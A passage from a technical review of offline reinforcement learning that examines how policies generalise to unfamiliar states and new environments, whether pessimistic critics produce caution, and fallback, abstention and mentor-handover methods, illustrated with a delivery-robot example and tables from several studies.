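A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating generalization. The researchers trained plain imitation on maze data twice, changing only how the network received the robot's position. One network received the two coordinates, and the other received 64 numbers, each of which changes smoothly from −1 to 1 as the robot crosses a particular line in the maze. Both forms contain the same information, since each can be computed from the other. The two policies had nearly identical training and validation errors, but the second had a lower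 evaluation error and performed much better. Policies that are equally accurate on the recorded states can therefore differ greatly on the states they reach, which is expected because the training losses are computed only on recorded states.

### Recordings with more mistakes

If unfamiliar states are the problem, one remedy is to include more of them in the dataset. Park and colleagues collected datasets from expert policies while adding different amounts of random noise to the actions. More noise makes the recorded actions worse, but it also pushes the agent off the expert's path, so the dataset includes what the expert does from there. IQL generally performed better with the noisier, broader data on two tasks, navigating a maze and turning a pen with a robotic hand.

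For the delivery robot, this would favor recordings of a driver who weaves along the corridor over recordings of one who always keeps to the middle, because the second set doesn't show what to do half a meter from the wall. More varied data sometimes hurt performance in the wrong-reward experiments, but that doesn't contradict this result, because the rewards here were correct.

Noise of this kind makes the data cover a wider band of states around the expert's path. It would rarely put the robot in the car park unless the expert already drove close to the door. Because the noise helps by adding states to the data, its benefit is not evidence about how a policy acts in states the data still lack.

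### Following the critic at test time

Park and colleagues also tested two methods that leave the data alone and use the critic after deployment. On-the-fly policy extraction, or OPEX, takes the policy's action and moves it a short way in the direction in which the critic's estimate rises fastest:

a ← a + β · ∇ₐQ(s, a)

The critic is frozen, and β sets the size of the step. The second method, test-time training (TTT), also freezes the critic but continues to adjust the policy's weights. It trains the policy on a mixture of recorded states and states visited since deployment, maximizing the critic's value minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy.

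OPEX and TTT were compared on eight tasks, again with eight seeds, against ordinary IQL and a method that samples several imitated actions and takes the one with the highest estimated value, much as BCQ does. OPEX and TTT did better than both on many tasks, often by a wide margin.

This is surprising at first, because offline methods were designed to avoid relying on the critic's values for unfamiliar inputs. But a frozen critic is less dangerous than one in training, because its errors no longer spread through backups and can only worsen actions where the robot encounters them.

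OPEX also limits the damage by moving the action only β times the critic's slope, whereas fully maximizing a linear critic would push the action to the edge of its range. The experiments used values of β from 0.0003 on the kitchen task to 1 on data from exploratory policies, so a suitable step in one task could be far too large in another.

The critic may also contain useful information that the policy has failed to learn. Advantage-weighted regression weights some recorded actions far more heavily than others. An action with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e², so the policy may effectively learn from a small part of the data. IQL's value training uses the data much more evenly. At the highest τ in these experiments, 0.9, it weights errors in one direction nine times as heavily as errors in the other. To see how much the policy step matters, Park and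 colleagues extracted policies from the same critics in different ways. On exploratory data from a simulated walker, advantage-weighted regression scored 99, while DDPG+BC, which follows the critic's gradient and adds an imitation term as TD3+BC does, scored 191. DDPG+BC was better or about as good in 15 of 16 settings.

This last explanation weakens the test-time results as evidence about unfamiliar states. OPEX adjusts the action in every state, and it started from policies trained with advantage-weighted regression. Part of its gain may come from improving actions in familiar states, which a better policy step would have done during training. Applying OPEX only in unfamiliar states would separate this effect from any gain in those states, but the published comparison doesn't do this.

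An emphasis on generalization conflicts less with the field's emphasis on pessimism than Park and colleagues suggest in calling the two "diametrically opposed". In the earlier car park example, the critic's values were 2.0 for stopping and 3.1 for accelerating. If stopping is a speed command of 0, accelerating is 1, and the value rises in a straight line between them, the slope is 1.1. With β = 0.3, OPEX raises the speed command by 0.33. A penalty that lowers every action's value in the state equally leaves the slope at 1.1, so OPEX still raises the speed command by 0.33.

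In the tested tasks, the critic's gradient apparently pointed toward better actions often enough that following it improved performance. In the car park example, following the gradient makes the robot drive faster. These experiments used IQL's critic, so they don't show what happens when a policy follows a CQL critic into unfamiliar states.

### Action error on an expert's states

How useful an average action error is depends on which policy visited the states it is averaged over. In its HalfCheetah test, *One-Step Flow Q-Learning* compared the actions of policies trained with two methods to an expert's actions, on states the expert had visited. The table below lists these errors with the two methods' ordinary scores.

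| Training data and method | Action error on expert states | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|
| Medium, one-step flow policy | 0.458 | 63.8 |
| Medium, diffusion policy | 0.462 | 51.1 |
| Medium replay, one-step flow policy | 0.560 | 51.2 |
| Medium replay, diffusion policy | 0.582 | 47.8 |

With medium data, the scores differ by 12.7 points, but the action errors differ by only 0.004. With replay data, the scores differ much less and the action errors differ more. The paper gives no error bars for the action errors, so even their order is uncertain. A policy that learned from mediocre running may seldom reach the states in an expert's fast, balanced stride, and mistakes in states it never reaches don't affect its return. This may be why error on the policy's own path predicted return well in Park and colleagues' work, while error on an expert's path predicts it poorly here.

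*One-Step Flow Q-Learning* also treats a higher return as a sign that a policy handles unfamiliar states better, because real runs often drift outside the data. But a higher return doesn't establish this, since return also rises when a policy acts better in familiar states or drifts less.

### Replaced starting states

Starting a policy in an unfamiliar state removes much of the effect of avoidance, because the policy's earlier choices no longer determine whether it gets there. *RAD* (2026) tests a planner this way. The planner looks up high-return recorded states and steers toward them. The researchers trained each method on medium-replay data, then started it in states from the corresponding random-policy datasets. The table gives each method's ordinary score, followed by its score from these starting states. The new planner builds on DiffuserLite.

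| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 45.5 → 37.9 | 95.0 → 63.6 | 77.2 → 50.6 |
| Decision transformer | 36.6 → 26.3 | 82.7 → 35.7 | 66.6 → 46.0 |
| DiffuserLite | 41.6 → 37.6 | 96.6 → 60.4 | 90.2 → 73.9 |
| MOPO | 53.1 → 62.3 | 67.5 → 39.5 | 39.0 → 78.6 |
| New planner | 44.4 → 39.2 | 100.4 → 90.2 | 93.5 → 85.8 |

CQL lost 17% of its score on HalfCheetah, 33% on Hopper and 34% on Walker2d. Over the three tasks it lost 30%, compared with 42% for decision transformer and 25% for DiffuserLite. CQL's loss falls between those of two methods that aren't pessimistic, so the results don't suggest that pessimism helped or hurt much.

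In *RAD*, MOPO's score on Walker2d appears to double when the starting states change. This is hard to believe, and the ordinary score of 39.0 is probably too low, since Mao and colleagues list 73.7 for MOPO on the same kind of data. The two papers' ordinary scores for MOPO differ by 16 to 35 points on all three tasks. For CQL they differ by at most about 6 points, so CQL's losses look real whichever paper's ordinary scores one uses.

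It is less clear how unfamiliar the new starting states were. Medium-replay data include everything the original agent recorded while learning, starting from when it could barely move, so states from a random policy may resemble the early recordings. The starts were also harder for a reason unrelated to familiarity. A random Hopper policy falls after about 22 steps, so in some of its states the robot is already falling, and perhaps no policy could recover. HalfCheetah runs don't end after a fall, which may explain why CQL lost least there. Running an expert policy from the same starts would show how much of the loss was unavoidable.

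### Starting in a deleted region

In a second test in *RAD*, the researchers ensured that the starting states were missing from the dataset by deleting every recorded run that entered the bottom-right region of a maze. They then started a simulated four-legged robot there. CQL scored 0.0 in both a medium and a large maze, down from its usual 65.8 and 20.8. DiffuserLite also scored 0.0 in both, down from 78.0 and 72.0. The paper's new planner scored 36.7 in the medium maze and 0.0 in the large one.

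CQL still scored 0.0 when the researchers kept 20% of the data from the region, whereas the new planner rose to 52.2 and 47.8. Missing states may therefore not fully explain CQL's failure. The region could be hard to start from, or deleting whole runs could have removed too much data from the rest of the maze. Training CQL on all the data and starting it in the same region would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

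Mao and colleagues ran a milder version with a point that moves across an open rectangular map toward a fixed goal. They deleted all transitions with states in one corner covering a quarter of the map, and started each policy at random points there. Over 1,000 test runs for each method and five seeds, IQL took an average of 37.7 steps to leave the deleted corner, while the method that trains the policy to return to recorded states took 22.8. IQL's normalized score was 335.0 and the other method's was 571.9 (scores on this task can go far above 100).

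IQL's policy had no training in that corner, so it relied on generalization to get out. IQL's scores also varied much more, with a spread of 114.9 points against 2.7 for the other method. One would expect this if IQL's loss does not determine the policy's behavior there and the outcome depends on chance factors in training, such as the network's initial weights.

### Disturbances during a run

Mao and colleagues also trained policies on standard datasets, started test runs normally, and then added random noise of size 0.5 to the actions for a varying number of steps. This noise is large, since actions usually lie between −1 and 1. CQL and TD3+BC scored below the correcting method at every level of disturbance and lost more of their performance.

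Of these tests, this one is the closest to somebody pushing the delivery robot through the door. However, the researchers measured the score and not the states that followed each push. Some disturbed runs may have stayed in states that the dataset covers, and a lower score may partly reflect the bad actions that the noise caused.

### A test on a physical robot arm

In simulation, researchers can start a policy in any state and let it fail, but such tests cost more on real robots. Ada, Oztop and Ugur (2024), in *Diffusion Policies for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran one on a UR10, a robot arm with six joints. The state is a point in a plane, and the action is another point. Which actions are correct depends on which part of the plane the state is in, and the demonstrations contain two kinds of correct action for each state. The test uses states that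 are not in the training data.

Ada and colleagues added a second output to a diffusion policy and trained it to reconstruct the state. They expected this to produce features that generalize to new states, where the existing diffusion policy was often unstable. In a simulated navigation task, they deleted several regions from the data, including the one around the goal, and their method outperformed the baseline by 167%.

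The robot task is a contextual bandit, where each run is a single action. A bad action can't carry the arm into a worse state, so the task doesn't measure the drift that makes unfamiliar states dangerous in longer runs. Ada and colleagues also left out double Q-learning to isolate the effect of their imitation loss. The experiment therefore tests how an imitation network generalizes, not whether a pessimistic critic makes a robot cautious.

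### High return is not caution

These experiments measured return, success, distance from an expert's action, the states a policy visited, or the time a policy took to leave a region, but none measured cautious behavior directly.

Average return favors a cautious policy only when the reward function penalizes the harm that caution prevents. Suppose researchers start the delivery robot in the car park 100 times. One policy drives at full speed, reaches the loading bay 80 times for a reward of 10, and hits something 20 times. Another stops and calls an operator every time, for a reward of 0. If collisions simply end the run, the first policy has an average return of 8 and a success rate of 80%, while the second scores 0 on both. If each collision instead gives a reward of −50, the first policy's average return falls to −2, which is lower than the second's.

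The maze tasks reward only reaching the goal, so CQL's score of 0.0 in the deleted region would be the same whether the robot stood still, wandered or overturned itself. The walking tasks penalize one kind of harm, because a fall ends a Hopper or Walker2d run and the robot loses the remaining reward, but a robot that stands still also scores poorly. The SafetyGymnasium experiments measured unsafe behavior, but over whole runs and not specifically in unfamiliar states.

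Researchers could run a direct test by reusing the deleted-region design with different measurements. They could start the robot in the missing region and record its speed, its collisions and whether it stops, separately from whether it reaches the goal. They would also have to make sure the policy can choose an action that limits harm there, such as stopping where there is no traffic.

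## Experiments on new environments and the amount of pessimism

The tests described so far kept the same environment, and only some of its states were unfamiliar. Operators may also move the delivery robot to another building, where nearly every state is missing from the records. The robot can't avoid unfamiliar states there, so it matters whether pessimism during training helps or hurts its choices in them.

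Researchers usually model generalization to new environments with a family of environments. A context, which stays fixed during a run, determines which environment the agent is in, such as a particular building or game level. The tests use different contexts from those in the training data. In a zero-shot test, the policy gets no further training in the new environment, so this comparison excludes methods that adapt during deployment.

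### Imitation and offline reinforcement learning on new game levels

*Improving Zero-shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Similarity Functions* (Mazoure, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) noted that techniques that help online agents generalize work poorly when the data are fixed. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for comparing offline methods on new environments. Most of the benchmark uses Procgen, a set of 16 video games with procedurally generated levels. A new level changes the layout, the appearance and some of the dynamics, but not the reward function.

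For each game, Mediratta and colleagues recorded a million transitions on 200 levels. One dataset came from an expert agent, and the other combined equal parts expert data and data from an earlier version of the agent that scored half as well. They trained BCQ, CQL, IQL, plain imitation and two transformer methods, chose settings on 50 other levels, and tested on 100 more.

Plain imitation scored highest on both the training levels and the new ones, with either dataset. The result for mixed data is surprising because offline reinforcement learning usually matches or beats imitation when some of the recorded behavior is poor. When Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested on a single level with mixed data, the offline reinforcement learning methods did match or beat imitation on most games, but they fell behind when the data came from many levels.

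This doesn't show that pessimism damages generalization, because on the mixed data every method's score fell by about the same amount from training levels to new ones. Suppose imitation scores 0.5 on the training levels and 0.4 on new ones, while CQL scores 0.3 and 0.2. Imitation does better on new levels only because it learned the training levels better.

Mediratta and colleagues suggest that offline methods do worse because they are risk-averse, avoiding actions not encountered in training and so falling back on poor policies in unfamiliar states. They didn't test this explanation, and it fits the training losses badly. CQL's penalty and IQL's weights apply only at recorded states, so neither rules out any action on a new level. BCQ does filter actions in every state. With the setting used here, its version for discrete actions allows only those to which an imitation network assigns at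 least half the probability of the most likely action. But that filter should make BCQ behave more like imitation on a new level, so it doesn't explain why BCQ did worse.

More varied data helped every method. Mediratta and colleagues kept the dataset at a million transitions but increased the number of levels from 200 to as many as 100,000, and returns on new levels rose considerably. Increasing the dataset to 10 million transitions from the same 200 levels helped only slightly. But they trained a new expert for each number of levels, so the recorded behavior may have changed along with the number of levels. The benefit of variety seems to come mostly from making new levels more familiar, as with the noisy recordings in Park and colleagues' experiments.

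### Later comparisons

Procgen is still used for this kind of test. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), for example, trains an agent inside a learned model of the games, again with 200 training levels, and compares it with BCQ, CQL, IQL and imitation learning.

Imitation has not done best in every experiment. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents on several tasks at once and tested them on new tasks with different layouts or numbers of agents. They used the same network design with three losses: imitation, CQL and implicit constraint Q-learning (ICQ), which, like IQL, learns values only from recorded actions. The table gives the average return on new tasks as a fraction of the return achieved by an agent trained online on each task.

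| Environment | Imitation | CQL | ICQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robots | 0.415 | 0.620 | 0.587 |
| Gathering food | 0.797 | 0.562 | 0.803 |
| Connecting points on a grid | 0.775 | 0.668 | 0.852 |
| Simulated combat | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| All tasks combined | 0.718 | 0.697 | 0.752 |

CQL scored about 50% higher than imitation in the warehouse task and about 30% lower in the food-gathering task. Hidaoui and colleagues attribute this to the data, which varied most in quality in the warehouse task and came mainly from expert play in the food task. They also attribute the contrast with the Procgen results to the data, saying that Mediratta and colleagues used only expert data. That can't be the full explanation, because imitation also did better on Procgen's mixed data. Whether CQL beats imitation in a new environment seems to depend heavily on the environment and the data, and neither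 comparison varies only the amount of pessimism.

Hidaoui and colleagues also found that variety mattered more than quantity. Training on the full set of tasks instead of one raised returns on new tasks by a factor of 3.2 on average. They prove a bound that fits this result:

loss on a new task ≤ largest loss on any training task + 2L · (distance to the nearest training task).

The distance measures how much rewards and transitions differ between two tasks, and L limits how fast any policy's return can change with that distance. Adding varied tasks makes it more likely that one of them is close to the new task.

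The distance is the largest difference at any single state-action pair, however rarely a policy visits that pair. It is large in the earlier example, even though the two environments differ only in whether a hidden truck is approaching and are identical outside the car park. With the value of L that Hidaoui and colleagues derive, the bound then exceeds the largest possible return, so it guarantees nothing about a new building that resembles the old one except for one dangerous place.

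### The case for mild pessimism

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that existing methods are too pessimistic and that this limits generalization. Their method, MCQ, gives an unsupported action a value just below that of the best supported one:

Q(s, a) ← max over supported a′ of Q(s, a′) − δ,

where δ is a small positive number. At the junction, where the left turn is worth 5, δ = 0.1 gives reversing a value of 4.9. This is far above its true value of 0, but it does no harm there because the left turn still has the highest value. MCQ is pessimistic only in this relative sense, whereas CQL aims for a policy value no higher than the true one.

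In practice, the algorithm can't reliably tell which actions are supported. It therefore minimizes

λ · average over (s, a) in D of (Q(s, a) − y)² + (1 − λ) · average over s in D, a from π of (Q(s, a) − y′)²,

where y is the usual backup target and y′ is the highest value among ten actions generated by an imitation model. The second average also includes the next state of each transition, so it covers states where a recording stops. But the target y′ there comes from the critic's own estimates at the same state, which no recorded reward has corrected. If the critic gives all ten imitated actions at the car park door a value of 12, the term trains the policy's action toward 12 as well.

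Under the heading "No erroneous overestimation will occur", Lyu and colleagues also bound how far y′ can exceed the value of the best supported action. The bound is looser than the heading suggests. With rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99 and an imitation model that is wrong by up to 1% of probability in each state, it allows y′ to exceed that value by about 18, where no return can be above 100.

On 15 standard walking and running datasets, MCQ averaged 79.2, compared with 68.9 for IQL, 67.6 for TD3+BC and 67.3 for CQL. Most of the advantage came from poor data. On the three datasets from random policies, MCQ averaged 25.8 and IQL 8.8, while on the three expert datasets the two methods scored about the same. Lyu and colleagues tuned λ for individual datasets, which may have helped MCQ somewhat.

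*Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea in two steps. The backup finds the highest value among actions close to recorded ones, then takes a weighted average of that value and the highest value of a recorded action. Suppose that, at the junction, the critic values the best recorded action at 5 and a slightly sharper left turn at 6. With equal weights, the backup uses 5.5. If the extra point is an error, only half of it enters the target, before discounting.

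These methods penalize unfamiliar actions mildly. Their losses cover recorded states, and MCQ's main tests use the same environment for training and testing. Lyu and colleagues claim better generalization when an agent moves from offline to online learning, but that agent continues to train in the same environment. Their results are good evidence against excessive penalties on unfamiliar actions, but they don't show whether a milder critic would help the robot in a new building.

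### Pessimism and symmetry

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, tested more directly how pessimism affects performance in new environments. They argue that the pattern of the pessimism matters more than its amount, particularly whether the pattern respects the symmetries of the task.

Their task uses a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow. The shoulder is fixed at some point on a circle, and the agent applies torque to both joints to bring the hand to the center. Rotating the whole arm around the center doesn't change the true value of any action, because the same torques still work. The network isn't given this symmetry, and its input coordinates change with the rotation. The training data cover four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and the tests use positions in between.

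Offline data can easily break such a symmetry. Suppose the delivery robot's building has two identical corridors, one running north and the other east, and the robot has stopped only in the one running north. CQL lowers the value of stopping in the east-running corridor, where the data contain no stops, but not in the north-running one. The network may then learn that the value of stopping depends on compass direction, and apply this false rule in the next building.

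Weltevrede and colleagues isolate the effect of pessimism by skipping offline learning and training a network to reproduce given pessimistic values. The agent then takes the action with the highest value under the network. Theorem 1 assumes that the given values are the same at every training rotation. If the best action's value exceeds every other action's value by a large enough gap, an infinitely wide network will, with high probability, act optimally at every new rotation. The required gap depends on the network, the training states, the true values and the required probability, but not on the amount of pessimism.

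Theorem 2 states that less pessimism can generalize worse. In some tasks there are two sets of pessimistic values that both produce optimal behavior in training, but only the far more pessimistic set does so in testing.

The proof uses a simple example. An agent starts somewhere on a circle and has one useful action, which earns 1 and ends the run, and two useless ones, which do nothing. With γ = 0.9, their true values are 1, 0.9 and 0.9 everywhere. The training values are lower than this at some positions:

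| Starting position | Useful action | Useless action A | Useless action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 90° | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 180° | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 270° | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

At every training point, no value is too high and the useful action has the highest value. But as the position changes, the pair of values for A and B moves around the corners of a square. A network that fits this movement as a smooth rotation gives B a value of about 1.11 at 45 degrees, which lies between two training points. Pessimism at the training points has therefore produced an overestimate between them, and the agent repeats B forever and earns nothing.

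The "milder" values of pessimism in Theorem 2 are still not small. In this example, the pessimism must exceed about 0.48 before B overtakes the useful action, even if the network follows the rotation perfectly. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a very small asymmetric penalty does harm.

Both proofs also contain a step that can fail when pessimism is large. They replace the magnitude of the pessimistic values with that of the true values because the pessimistic values are lower, but a lower value can have a larger magnitude. For example, if the true value is 1 and the pessimism is 10, the pessimistic value is −9. The gap that Theorem 1 requires could therefore grow with the pessimism, so the proof doesn't establish the claim about arbitrarily large amounts of pessimism.

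The arm experiment gives better evidence for large amounts of pessimism. Weltevrede and colleagues trained ordinary networks with 50 random seeds and tested them at 100 new rotations, where the best possible return is about 1.

| Amount of pessimism | Symmetric, training | Symmetric, new rotations | Asymmetric, training | Asymmetric, new rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
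| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

As the pessimism grew from 0.01 to 10, return at new rotations rose from 0.76 to 0.99 with symmetric pessimism and fell from 0.76 to 0.23 with asymmetric pessimism. At 10, the network with asymmetric pessimism also did badly at the training rotations, so poor generalization explains only part of that fall. The drop from 0.76 to 0.68 is clearer evidence of poor generalization, because return at the training rotations was still perfect at that point.

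The gain from symmetric pessimism also depends on how Weltevrede and colleagues applied the penalty. They subtracted it only from actions that were not the best, using values from an agent trained online. A larger penalty therefore widened the gap between the best action and the rest, which made the ranking less likely to change at new rotations. In offline learning, the best action isn't known in advance. If an offline algorithm lowered the values of all actions equally, the gap would stay the same, as it did in the car park example.

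This result may count against mild pessimism in new environments. MCQ values unsupported actions just below the best supported one, and small gaps led to the worst generalization among the symmetric values tested. But Weltevrede and colleagues did not test MCQ, so this is only a prediction.

*Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also argues that pessimism can help in new environments. Its setting is different, because the agent always starts in the same state and can't observe which environment it is in.

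### Training the actor to respect a symmetry

Weltevrede and colleagues then trained IQL and CQL on ten recorded runs from a single shoulder position. In the mixed dataset, half the runs came from an expert and half from the same expert taking random actions 60% of the time. They compared two ways of using the known symmetry. Data augmentation adds copies of the recorded states, rotated by multiples of 90 degrees, and trains on them as usual. A consistency loss instead adds a term that penalizes differences in the network's output:

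average over s in D of (output at s − output at rotated s)².

For IQL, this second average trains the actor at unrecorded states without needing rewards or transitions from them. It only requires the actor to take the same action at an unrecorded state as at the corresponding recorded one.

| Method and data | No use of symmetry | Data augmentation | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
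| IQL, mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| IQL, suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| CQL, expert | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| CQL, mixed | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CQL, suboptimal | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

On mixed data, the consistency loss raised IQL's return at new rotations from 0.34 to 0.96. Applying it to IQL's critic alone did not help on mixed data (0.33 against 0.34). This directly supports the point that an actor that runs without its critic doesn't benefit from better critic values at unseen states. For CQL, where the loss applies to the critic, it was clearly better than data augmentation only on expert data.

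The evidence comes from one simulated task with an exact symmetry that the researchers knew beforehand. They don't know whether the result holds for looser changes, such as adding noise to images, and the theory assumes infinitely wide networks. Buildings are rarely exact rotations of one another. Assuming a false symmetry could also be dangerous, for example if the designer treats two corridors as equivalent but only one has forklift traffic.

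### Competent action and cautious action

All these experiments measure competence, meaning how well a policy pursues its task in a new environment. Like the earlier tests of return, they don't measure caution. A policy can have either quality without the other, or both. A robot would have both if it drove where it knew the way and stopped elsewhere.

Better generalization doesn't necessarily make a policy more cautious. A consistency loss copies whatever the actor has learned in one place to the rotated version of that place. If the robot drives fast through an empty loading bay, it will learn to drive fast through the rotated one, even if that one is full of people. The robot needs less caution where its policy has generalized correctly, but it still needs some way to limit harm where the policy hasn't.

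The second part of Mediratta and colleagues' benchmark comes closest to measuring caution. It uses WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent reads a product description, browses the pages and decides what to buy. An exact match earns the full reward, and a partial match earns part of it. The agents learned from human demonstrations for 398 descriptions and were tested on 500 new ones. On the training descriptions, BCQ bought exact matches slightly more often than the imitation agent did, but its average score was lower. Mediratta and colleagues infer that BCQ buys only at high confidence, while the imitation agent also buys at lower confidence and collects partial rewards.

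Declining a doubtful purchase would be a cautious action. But imitation had the higher score and the higher rate of exact matches on the new descriptions, so the pattern that suggested caution appeared only on familiar tasks. These two measures also can't establish caution. Suppose one agent buys 40 times in 100 attempts and gets 30 exact matches and 10 products that earn half the reward. Another buys all 100 times, with the same 40 results and 60 products that earn nothing. Both have a 30% success rate and an average score of 35 out of 100, but counting their purchases would distinguish them.

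## Methods that give a policy something cautious to do

A store always lets a shopping agent decline to buy, and declining does no harm. The delivery robot has no comparable option in the car park unless a designer provides one and makes sure the robot chooses it there. The designer can reward the robot for abstaining, have it switch to a fallback controller, let it ask a person for help, or train it to change its behavior as it learns more about where it is.

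### Rewarding abstention

A network's predictions for unfamiliar images and text often drift toward the best constant prediction. Kang and colleagues set the rewards so that this constant prediction leads the policy to make a cautious choice.

In their task, an agent classifies an image or abstains. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining. The network predicts the reward for each option, and the agent takes the option with the highest one. With ten equally common classes, any fixed answer is right 10% of the time, so the best constant prediction is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. If the predictions reach these constants, the agent abstains.

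A much smaller drift can be enough. Suppose the network predicts a reward of 0.9 for the right class on a clear image. If noise moves every prediction a fraction w of the way toward its constant, here −3.5, this prediction becomes 0.9 − 4.4w, which is negative once w exceeds about 0.2.

Kang and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets. They compared it with an ordinary classifier and with an "oracle" that was given the rewards and whose confidence was adjusted using the shifted test images. All three earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward-predicting agent and the oracle abstained more often, while the classifier almost never did. The reward-predicting agent outperformed the classifier by a growing margin and stayed fairly close to the oracle.

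The ordinary classifier is easy to beat because it learned only which option is best, and abstaining was never the best option in training. A harder comparison would be a classifier that abstains whenever its confidence is below 80%, the break-even point for these rewards. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the drift rather than from learning how heavily mistakes are penalized.

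Offline data could reverse the effect. Kang and colleagues trained their network on the rewards of both right and wrong answers, but an offline dataset contains only the rewards of actions that somebody took. The constant for an action is then its average reward in the cases where somebody took it. If experts had labeled the images and been right 95% of the time, the average for a typical class would be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−4) = 0.75, and an agent that drifted to the constants would always guess. If the robot's operators accelerated only where the way was clear, accelerating would have a high average reward, and drift would make the robot bolder in the car park.

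In a sequential task, abstaining also has to remain acceptable over time. Abstaining on an image ends the task, but a robot that stops is still in the car park at the next step and has to choose again. Its critic would have to learn the long-term value of stopping, which requires records of stops as well as of dangerous actions. The robot would also have to choose its actions by the critic's values, which TD3+BC and IQL don't do after deployment. Finally, the critic's values would have to drift toward a constant, but if its input is only a few sensor readings, they seem more likely to grow linearly.

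### Detecting unfamiliar states and switching to a fallback

A separate detector can give each state an unfamiliarity score, and a fallback controller takes over from the learned policy when the score exceeds a threshold. This avoids relying on how the policy network extrapolates. The fallback might stop the robot or drive it slowly along a fixed route. Unlike MOReL's HALT state, which exists only in the learned model used for training, the fallback controller runs on the real robot.

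Suppose the robot makes 10,000 decisions in familiar places and 20 in the car park. With a low threshold, the detector catches 90% of the unfamiliar states and wrongly flags 1% of the familiar ones. With a high threshold, it catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.1%. The robot loses 1 point for the time wasted by each false alarm. The last two columns give the total points lost to misses and false alarms for two different penalties per miss.

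| Threshold | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Total if a miss costs 50 | Total if a miss costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 | 2 | 100 | 200 | 110 |
| High | 12 | 8 | 10 | 410 | 50 |

The low threshold is better if a miss usually leads to a serious collision, and the high one is better if the policy generalizes fairly well. Unfamiliar states are so rare that 100 of the low threshold's 118 alarms are false, even though the detector is wrong about only 1% of familiar states. If half of the robot's decisions in a new building are in unfamiliar places, the low threshold stops it at 45% of all decisions for that reason alone, and it may get little work done.

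Choosing a threshold is hard because the designer has no examples of the unfamiliar states that the robot will meet. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) propose a way to simulate them. They train a deliberately weak agent on a few of the training tasks, let the original agent act as an expert who can take over, and pick the threshold that works best for this pair. The real test uses new tasks, with the original agent as the novice and a more capable agent as the expert. Each step of expert control carries a penalty.

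One study compared 23 methods for deciding when a novice policy should hand over control, in 19 environments that included grid mazes, Procgen games and simulated robot arms. Some of the methods hand over control when the novice's network is unsure which action to take. Others use Deep SVDD, a detector that learns to map familiar inputs into a small sphere and flags inputs that land far from its center. No method came first in more than three environments. Handing over at random, with a well-chosen probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Methods based on the novice's confidence did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten environments.

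This is discouraging for detectors, since a random rule uses no information about the state. An agent can still act well in an unfamiliar state, so detecting unfamiliar states accurately may not show when the agent needs help. Better rules seem possible. When Danesh and colleagues trained a handover rule directly on the test tasks with the expert present, the rule substantially outperformed the existing methods in ten environments. But they measured reward minus a penalty for using help, which doesn't count harm separately, and they didn't test the offline methods discussed here. Confidence scores would also be hard to get from TD3+BC, whose actor outputs a single action, and from the original IQL, whose policy has a fixed spread.

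The experts in these tests were competent at the new tasks, but a controller that only stops may not be. A one-legged robot that stops moving its leg falls over, and abruptly stopping a drug may harm a patient. Stopping also takes time. The delivery robot at 3 meters per second, braking at 1.5 meters per second squared, needs 3² / (2 × 1.5) = 3 meters to stop. If the detector reacts when a person is 2 meters ahead, the robot hits the person even though the alarm was correct.

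Stopping is a safe fallback only if the robot can stop in time, can safely stay where it stops, and will eventually get help or a way out. The designer needs information from outside the dataset to know this. Switching back to the learned policy can also cause trouble. If the fallback reverses the robot toward the door until its score drops below the threshold, the learned policy may drive it straight out again.

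### Asking a mentor

Unlike a fixed fallback, a person who understands the situation can choose whether to stop or drive on. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealized pessimistic agent that can let a mentor choose its next action. The mentor could be a human or a policy already known to be safe.

The agent starts with a large collection of world models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It gives each model a probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it acts. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β. The pessimistic value of a plan is its lowest expected return under any of the selected models, and the agent prefers the plan with the highest pessimistic value.

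Suppose the robot has three models of the car park and two plans. Returns run from 0 to 1.

| World model | Probability | Return from driving on | Return from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Parked cars | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Fast traffic | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |

With β = 0.8, the agent considers only the first two models. The pessimistic values are 0.7 for driving on and 0.4 for stopping, so it drives on. With β = 0.95, it must include the third model. The values are now 0 for driving on and 0.3 for stopping, so it stops. The agent values each plan using the model in which that plan does worst. Unlike a penalty that lowers every action's value equally, this kind of pessimism can therefore reverse the ranking, but only if one of the models includes the danger.

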